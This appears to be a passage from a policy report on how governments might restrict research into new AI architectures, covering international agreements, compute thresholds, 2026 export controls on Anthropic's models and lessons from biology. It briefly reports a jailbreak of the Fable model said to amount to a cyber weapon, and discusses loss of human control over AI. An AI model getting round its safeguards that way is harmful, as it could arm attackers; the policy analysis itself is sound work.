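Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic even about restricting AI within one country, but more hopeful about that than about restraint between countries. A company in a race may be unable to slow down alone, but a government can slow every company in the country and punish those that cheat. No institution has that power over countries, and Carlsmith doubts that people should want one, since it would resemble a world government.

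It's also harder for rival states to agree on when research can resume. Within one country, a developer can show a neutral regulator how its system works, and the regulator can keep the details from competitors. If an international body did this, the US would expect Chinese staff to pass its secrets to Beijing, and China would have the same worry about American staff. Leaked methods could speed up any hidden project and shorten the time the pause stayed safe. The leading country would have to risk giving away its lead in methods instead of just freezing it.

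Conditional permission is milder than a ban and probably easier to pass domestically, but rivals could find a ban easier to agree on because nobody would have to explain a new design to an inspector. Conditions would be more practical if the required disclosures revealed little about the design. Redwood's depth measure, stated as a multiple of a public model's depth, is a good example.

Any agreement would still need a way to detect secret research, and Carlsmith considers algorithmic work much harder to monitor than data centres. He guesses that a large coalition could keep the most dangerous systems from appearing for at least a few years by controlling compute. Countries already accept some similar limits, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and international nuclear inspections. But Carlsmith fears that an agreement strong enough to work could concentrate power dangerously, especially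 if it merged AI development into one project.

### Restricting only if others do

A country can protect itself from cheating by passing a restriction that takes effect only when a rival adopts an equivalent one, and lapses if the rival breaks its own. If both countries did this in the prisoner's dilemma and each could see what the other was doing, neither could get 4 by cheating or be left with 0. They would get 3 each if both restricted research and 1 each if neither did.

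Inspectors don't need to catch all cheating to deter it. Suppose each country has a probability, d, of catching the other early enough to respond by permitting the research itself. If cheating is worth 4 when it goes uncaught and 1 when it is caught, its expected value is 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. This is less than the 3 each country gets when both restrict if d is above one third, so inspectors who caught half of all cheating would be enough. But if successful cheating were worth 10, they would need to catch more than 78% of it. And if a secret project could win a decisive advantage before anyone noticed, the threat to respond would not deter it.

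The Sanders-Casar bill would apply whatever other countries did. Its pause would end when a federal regulator had rules in place, and its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Making both depend on China would answer much of ITIF's objection, but it would also give China a veto over American safety rules. That might be acceptable for a burdensome ban, but it makes less sense for a light requirement such as testing, which could be worthwhile even if no rival copied it.

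A country with a lead could also restrict research first, for a fixed period shorter than its lead, and continue only if its rivals followed. This would show good faith while giving up only part of the lead, although a government that overestimated its lead could fall behind without realising it.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the proposed Manchester Compact would rest on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. It also says that people should be able to tell when a system is going wrong and step in, and that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage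 those risks. Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027.

None of this restricts research into a particular architecture, but a strict version of the rule about stepping in could exclude a design whose reasoning nobody can follow. Much will depend on the technical standards that AISI plans to propose before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

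The timetable is slow even by Burnham's account. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, reports that he told MPs November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. Some in the British government think the first step is standards that AI companies could largely oversee themselves. A formal global agreement would be harder, and the US, China or both would probably resist it.

Washington's current position leaves little room for such an agreement. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The same month, TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that all G20 members, including China, had backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators and rules about demonstrated harms. Restricting an untried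 architecture would fit poorly with those principles, because nobody has yet been able to show that it causes harm.

Beijing's position is more mixed. When Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that fear-mongering would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). China also prefers its own institutions. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) describes a new AI cooperation organisation, headquartered in China, that 29 countries founded in July without the US. But at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is very close to Burnham's principle.

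The US and China have also begun to cooperate directly. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Before that meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sharing testing practices is a much smaller step, but it could help both governments agree on how dangerous a new architecture is, and without that they are unlikely to agree to restrict it.

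## What powers over AI research do governments have now?

Until governments reach an international agreement, any restriction on a new architecture has to come from national or European law. Most of the AI law in force in December 2026 applies to large models or products and does not cover research. American export controls and secrecy rules come closest to covering research itself, but Congress wrote them for other technologies.

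### Europe exempts research and regulates large models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two exemptions for research. The first covers systems and models that somebody develops and uses only for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory in Paris could invent a latent-reasoning architecture, train a model with it and study the result without having to report to anyone under the Act, as long as it didn't sell the model or test it on the public.

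The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, most strictly when they pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Goemans and colleagues note that the Act's accompanying code of practice adds monitoring after release.

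A company that trains a model in order to sell it may therefore have duties during training. Those duties depend on the plan to sell, so a developer that kept a powerful model in-house and used it only for AI research would mostly escape them.

The Commission has two ways to respond if a new architecture makes the threshold obsolete. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for such a change. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. Designation looks more useful when a new architecture has unexpected capabilities, because the Commission can wait to see what the model does. Neither power lets the Commission restrict the research that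 produced the model.

A European ban on a line of research would also have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which states that scientific research shall be free of constraint. Germany's constitution has a similar guarantee. The Charter allows limits that are proportionate and serve a real public interest, so a court would ask whether a milder measure would have worked. A duty to report large experiments would probably pass that test, but a ban on small experiments, based on a forecast that is usually wrong, would be much harder to defend.

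### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI statute, and AISI tests models by agreement with the companies. In September 2026 an MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and members of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems. Mondaq (2026) reports that the government rejected the shutdown powers, arguing that Britain can't "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere. A British researcher working on a new architecture therefore faces no restriction specific to AI.

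China comes closer to regulating AI research itself. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. But separate rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, require a committee to approve research that carries ethical risks. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include developing algorithms that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people could get hurt.

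These categories concern what a system might do to people or to public opinion. None of them covers gains in capability, and it isn't clear that a new general-purpose architecture would fall into any of them. But a Chinese official who wanted to delay such a project could already send it to a committee, whereas officials in London and Brussels have no such committee.

### Three American state laws

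Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced AI models, so three states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

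SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models, which European law mostly does not. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use. A company that built a new kind of model and used it only for AI research would still have to assess it if the model's training passed the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and follows the same model, but from 2028 it will require an annual independent audit, which no other state does.

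None of the three laws requires permission to train a model or limits the methods a researcher may try. A company can use any architecture in a large training run if it writes down the risks and reports what goes wrong. The laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

The duty to publish a framework applies only to companies above the revenue threshold. A start-up with $3 billion from investors, no product or revenue, and a plan to replace the transformer could therefore train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without publishing one. Such start-ups are among the companies most likely to commit all their resources to a new paradigm.

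### How a compute threshold misses a new architecture

The number of operations in a training run is only a stand-in for capability, and the same number yields more capability as methods improve. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today, and the compute it needs falls threefold a year (the slowest of the main estimates), then in three years it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴. That is far below the American thresholds and well below the European one. The last column below uses the twentyfold rate that Scher expects for catching up.

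| Years later | Operations needed if they fall threefold a year | Operations needed if they fall twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² |

At the slow rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below Europe's threshold in just over two years, and at the fast rate in about nine months. A new architecture could have the same effect immediately. If it needed a twelfth of the compute, the first model to use it could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and still be under every threshold.

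Leading developers use efficiency gains to train more capable models, so their training runs stay above a fixed compute threshold, while developers behind them can fall below it. That is a decent defence of thresholds if a regulator cares mainly about the most capable model in the world, but a new paradigm could let someone with modest compute overtake the leaders without crossing the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a similar argument for restricting research as well as compute. It points out that people learn from far less data than AI does, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible.

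Compute thresholds are also hard to apply to some of the candidate designs. They don't count the compute a model uses while it works on a problem, although developers can now make models considerably more capable by increasing it. The thresholds would be even harder to apply to a model that kept learning after release. California counts later modifications towards the total, but if a million copies each learn a little from their own users, it isn't clear whether to add those operations together.

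Lowering the threshold every year would help with its gradual erosion, but would also cover many old and harmless models. The European Commission could do this fairly quickly. In California, the legislature would have to pass a new law each time, because the state department that reviews the definitions every year can only recommend changes.

### The export controls of June 2026

The American federal government had no comparable statute in 2026, but it still took two of the world's most capable models off the market.

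On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Training compute is not a criterion, so a model with an efficient new architecture would still be covered if it was good enough at hacking. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of the development, publication or release of AI models.

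Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everybody.

The two sides disagreed about the reason. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon and Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

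On 26 June, a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The government then lifted the controls altogether after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). Fable 5 was back in public use on 1 July (Addington, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, 2026).

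OpenAI seems to have understood that it was expected to cooperate. On the day of the second letter, it gave only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and Sam Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that a framework is voluntary "in name only" when the government has just punished a company that wouldn't cooperate. In October, when the framework was still secret, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

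"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how the largest American developers released their most capable models that summer, though two cases are not many and the Center is a progressive think tank that often criticises Trump. The executive order's disclaimer contradicts this description less directly than the Center suggests, because the disclaimer limits only what the order itself authorises, and Commerce relied on a different law. The Center does want Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly sees the problem as the lack of a standard process for assessing a model and choosing a proportionate remedy.

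This system applies only to models that somebody wants to release. A company that trained a new kind of model and kept it secret would not need approval.

### Could an export order reach an unpublished method?

Export law may fit a secret research method better than it fits Fable. The rules cover the release of "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Telling a foreign national in California about controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce had previously held that technology is not released unless it is revealed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* adds that three of the department's advisory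 opinions do not treat remote use of software as an export.

Most of these problems don't arise with a design document for an unreleased architecture. The document is information, developers need it to build a model, and a colleague who reads it has clearly received it. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export rules have long covered source code and technical data that isn't public.

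Suppose a Californian company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, and the Commerce Department sends it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. If 40 of the 100 researchers on the project were neither citizens nor permanent residents, the company would have to take them off it or get a licence. The other 60 could continue, so the letter would slow the work badly without forbidding it. Its effect would depend on the researchers' citizenship and residency rather than on how dangerous the method was. Rozenshtein similarly worries that controls on model weights could shut out some of the people who know how to fix a problem and, in the long run, drive foreign talent away.

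Commerce would still need a legal ground, and the June letter cited two. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) argues that the underlying statute covers technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as commercial AI. The second is a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says nobody had ever extended that rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer of Anthropic's sued on 23 June, claiming that the department had exceeded its authority, but the controls ended a week later, so the courts may never rule on that claim.

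The larger gap is that export rules don't apply to published information, or to the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, which covers most work at universities. The rules are therefore strongest when a method is a company's trade secret, and they stop applying once it is public. They can help a government keep a discovery away from China, but they are much less useful if it wants nobody to have the discovery. For that, the government would also have to stop the company from publishing, which would face a First Amendment challenge.

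### Free speech and the encryption cases

In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and he sued because he needed a licence to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. In 1996 a federal district court accepted that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is a form of speech. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing encryption source code.

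The case has less legal force than its reputation suggests. The full appeals court withdrew the 1999 ruling so that it could rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the litigation ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher also stress that the judges did not extend their reasoning to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected but that judges should also consider what the code can do.

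Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. Engineers write training algorithms, discuss them and teach them to students, so the First Amendment probably protects them. Nobody uses a trillion weights to express an idea, so weights probably aren't protected. Architectures belong in the same category as algorithms, because a short paper and a few pages of code can describe one completely. Constitutional protection is therefore strongest at the earliest stage of research, when regulators can also see the least of what researchers are doing.

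A secrecy rule for AI papers would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. The usual test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers go on publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Classification alone wasn't enough to stop them, and the government couldn't show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

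The government did win once, in 1979, when a district judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, point out that everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas the government had no comparable evidence about AI. The government has more evidence now, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. But those incidents involved finished models, and a judge would want to know what they prove about a design that nobody has trained at scale.

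Rules on releasing models should be easier to defend in court. Even if a model counts as speech, the government may require a licence if it sets clear standards, decides promptly, allows an appeal to a judge and accepts the burden of justifying a refusal. The letter to Anthropic met few of these conditions, and Rozenshtein calls it "standardless". The government can also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof of an imminent attack. That precedent is most useful when the danger is concrete, such as a model that gives instructions for making a biological weapon, but a judge might find the loss of human control over AI too speculative.

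A cap on experiments would probably be legally safer than a limit on publication, because running ten thousand chips for a month looks more like conduct than speech, and the US Supreme Court has never recognised a right to do experiments. Duties to disclose are also open to challenge. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, arguing that it compels speech. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law but said that xAI might well win in the end. An appeal is under way. If xAI wins, a state that wanted developers to publish how much reasoning an architecture can hide would have to draft the rule very carefully, or have them report privately to a regulator.

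Few scholars have worked on any of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published Mark and Scher's paper. It presents the revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point.

### Knowledge that is secret from birth

In one field of science, American law allows private research to be secret by default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of the nuclear material inside them. Officials normally have to decide to classify a document, but restricted data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private laboratory, as Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains. The rule may already apply to an AI model that produces information about nuclear weapons, but that depends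 on the subject of the model's answer, not on the model's architecture.

The government has seldom used this power against private researchers. The Federation of American Scientists once reported only one case, then corrected itself when officials remembered two others, involving laser methods for separating isotopes and a private company's work on laser fusion in the early 1970s. Prosecutions are also rare. A trial can expose the secret it is meant to protect, and Mark and Scher found that people who leak nuclear secrets usually face charges under the Espionage Act instead.

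No agency has the authority to classify private AI research in this way. The ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under its rules, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need, and they would nearly always have such doubt about an untested architecture. An older power lets the government keep patent applications secret on national security grounds, but a company can avoid it by not applying for a patent.

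Congress would therefore have to pass a new law, and it would have to be explicit, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect Congress to spell out any power of great economic or political importance. The new agency would then have to work quickly. Mark and Scher list the steps an agency normally takes before it can collect a new set of information from companies, and these add up to 268 days. They warn that a change in model architecture could mean starting again. In 268 days, even at the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than half. Congress could exempt the agency from these procedures, and existing law already allows shortcuts in an emergency.

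The nuclear comparison is weakest when it comes to identifying what should be secret. A physicist generally knows whether a calculation concerns the design of a bomb, but an AI researcher who finds a slightly better way to arrange the layers of a network may not learn that it is a major discovery until someone tries it on a hundred thousand chips two years later. By then the researcher would probably have presented it at a conference.

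## What happened when other sciences restricted research?

Biologists have several times restricted research whose dangers were still mostly guesswork, which makes their experience a closer parallel to the problem facing AI regulators than nuclear secrecy is. They have tried to restrict work on recombinant DNA, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, inherited changes to human genes, and "mirror" organisms that nobody can build yet. The results range from a pause that everyone seems to have respected to a dispute over definitions that has lasted fifteen years.

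### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. No law covered the work, so the scientists decided for themselves what to do. In 1974, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee to draft guidelines, and a conference.

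According to Time's *Doomsday*, the moratorium covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. It had no legal force, but nobody appears to have broken it.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters, and replaced the moratorium with graded rules. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) matched the level of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning the genes for dangerous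 toxins.

NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The rules are still in force. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but require less paperwork for low-risk research.

Scientists observed the pause on recombinant DNA experiments. It's much less clear that the pause prevented any harm, because five decades of recombinant DNA research have caused no known epidemic and the original experiments were probably safer than people feared. But the seven-month delay was worth it because it gave scientists time to work out how to contain the experiments.

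The later rules burdened some researchers more than others because they were stricter about human genes than about synthetic DNA, which chemists make from scratch. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England, where it failed. Scientists working with Genentech, a start-up in California, used synthetic DNA and succeeded first. Restricting one method had shifted the work to another, which in this case did no harm.

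### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other agent a new or stronger ability, often to find out which mutations to watch for in nature. In 2011 the public learned that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The Obama administration responded that October by pausing funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

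The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue. Five of those 10 concerned MERS. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test treatments were adapting the virus to infect mice. The pause covered this work because it made the virus more dangerous to a mammal, even though the research was meant to protect people.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing risky proposals individually. This system missed work that worried many people. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had used NIH money for experiments in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Officials decided the restrictions didn't apply, because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. One of the combined viruses then made mice sicker than the original had, which is the kind of surprise a review is supposed to anticipate. NIH says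 these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have become it.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH stopped accepting applications for it two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House missed its early September deadline for a permanent policy (Reason, 2025), and the policy came out almost eleven months late.

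The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful, easier to transmit, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. An independent board reviews projects that might meet both conditions, normally within 90 days.

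The seven outcomes alone would cover much ordinary medical research. A scientist who exposes tuberculosis bacteria to a new drug to see how they might evolve to survive it is producing resistance to a treatment. Adapting MERS to mice changes the range of hosts it can infect. Whether research is covered therefore depends almost entirely on the part about consequences, which is a matter of judgement.

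Scientists have to make that judgement first, in writing. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous research, they can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. They face no penalty for abandoning a harmless project, so a cautious scientist has good reason to avoid any research that might be judged dangerous.

The policy also leaves gaps. It doesn't ban purely computational work, including the design of new agents, unless it involves a country or institution on a government list of concern. It doesn't ban privately funded research either, although an institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report any such work it does with other funds. The government acknowledges that stopping private research would require a new law.

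The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that they will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding which research is high-risk.

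Supporters see the flexibility as an advantage. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), and a list can't include something nobody has made yet. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case treatment of grey areas and notes that most of the seven categories come from a 2004 report. In a later essay, *Headwinds and harm*, he challenges his opponents to name one drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that the dangerous kind of research has helped produce. The challenge is fair, but it leaves out the use of such research to decide which natural viruses to watch.

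By late 2026 the new system was only partly in place. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged were to stay paused until it set out its requirements. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees.

The restrictions are hard to call a success. They delayed some risky experiments, but nobody can show that they prevented an outbreak, and they did nothing about work funded by other governments.

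### Inherited changes to human genes

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so any child passes the change on to later generations. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier after 2012, and in 2015 a Chinese team reported the first edited human embryos, which could not have developed into babies.

Many rules against inherited changes to the human genome already existed. More than two dozen European countries had ratified a 1997 convention against such changes, and Britain treated implanting an edited embryo as a crime. From late 2015, Congress barred the American drugs regulator from considering a trial. China's guidelines for fertility clinics had prohibited the practice since 2003, but carried no criminal penalties. UN News (2015) reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee said people should alter the genome only for medical reasons and without changing it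 for descendants. The committee also called for a moratorium, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. These norms mostly allowed laboratory research on embryos but ruled out using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. The medical case was weak, because doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from passing it to his child. A Chinese court found that He and his colleagues had forged ethics papers, and sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known about his plans or about the pregnancy, but none of them warned the public.

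China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison. A World Health Organization committee recommended a registry of trials and a way to report violations. Leading scientists asked for a formal international moratorium in 2019, but governments never agreed to one.

No further births from edited embryos have come to light, so the norm seems to have held fairly well since 2018, but investors may soon test it. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be made safe.

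### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite form of every such molecule.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria. They estimated that creating one was at least a decade away, and concluded that nobody should do so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had previously regarded building a mirror organism as a long-term goal.

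They said that funders should refuse work aimed at creating a mirror organism, and that nobody should make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs. A mirror bacterium might manufacture them more cheaply, but chemists can make them without one, so stopping short of an organism gives up very little.

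Institutions responded quickly for a danger so far off:

- Several American funders ruled out such projects, while UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity.
- The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, from March 2026, called for red lines and suggested a global forum to define them.
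- In July 2026 the U.S. government included mirror organisms in its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. But no binding international ban exists, and most of the restrictions don't cover privately funded research.

It's too early to say that this has worked. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the EU, the US and China have all funded work towards one. Scientists' restraint will be tested earlier, probably over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, so a mirror version could be a very good way to make mirror drugs and also a large step towards a mirror cell. WHO notes that some scientists see it as a red line.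 Participants in a workshop at the US National Academies suggested setting technical milestones at which everyone would stop and review the evidence, but some thought it too early to choose particular measures. Some of the scientists behind the 2024 warning argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint won't be enough without lasting policy.

### Which of these conditions does AI research have?

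People who study these cases often point to four conditions that make restraint easier. When only a few laboratories do the research, they can watch one another. When a public funder pays for it, the funder can attach rules to its grants without a new law. Research that needs special materials is easier to trace, and research with little commercial value has few powerful defenders. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met these conditions.

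| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Pathogens, 2014 | Germline editing, 2018 | Mirror life, 2026 | New AI architectures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only for large training runs |
| Mostly public funding | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Visible materials | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Only for large training runs |
| Little commercial value | At first | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

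Germline editing fits the theory, since it met the fewest conditions and is the only case with a flagrant violation. The pathogen research met all four conditions but still produced the longest dispute, which the theory doesn't explain. Its defenders believe the research protects people from pandemics, so they think a ban increases the danger. Hardly anyone believes a mirror bacterium would protect people. AI looks more like the pathogen case in this respect, since many researchers expect more capable systems to help find security flaws and make later systems safe.

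Money is the biggest obstacle to restricting AI research the way other sciences were restricted. NIH could enforce its rules in 1976 by threatening to withhold grants, but private companies fund most frontier AI research. A ban on public funding would mainly affect universities, which would otherwise do much of the work on understanding new designs. Recombinant DNA also had little commercial value in 1974, but within a few years companies were racing to make insulin with it. The rules loosened over the same period, though it is hard to tell how much of this was due to business influence and how much to reassuring evidence about safety. A profitable new AI architecture would probably have influential backers from the start.

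If a rule on AI research applied to large training runs, violations might be easier to detect than a modified embryo in a fertility clinic. Small experiments have none of the conditions that helped restrictions work in other sciences, since thousands of people can run them on ordinary equipment.

It also seems to have helped that the people who called for restraint could practise it themselves. Berg put off an experiment in his own laboratory, and some of the scientists who warned about mirror life gave up their own ambition to create it. By contrast, the AI company staff who helped write the 2025 appeal for readable reasoning don't decide what their employers build.

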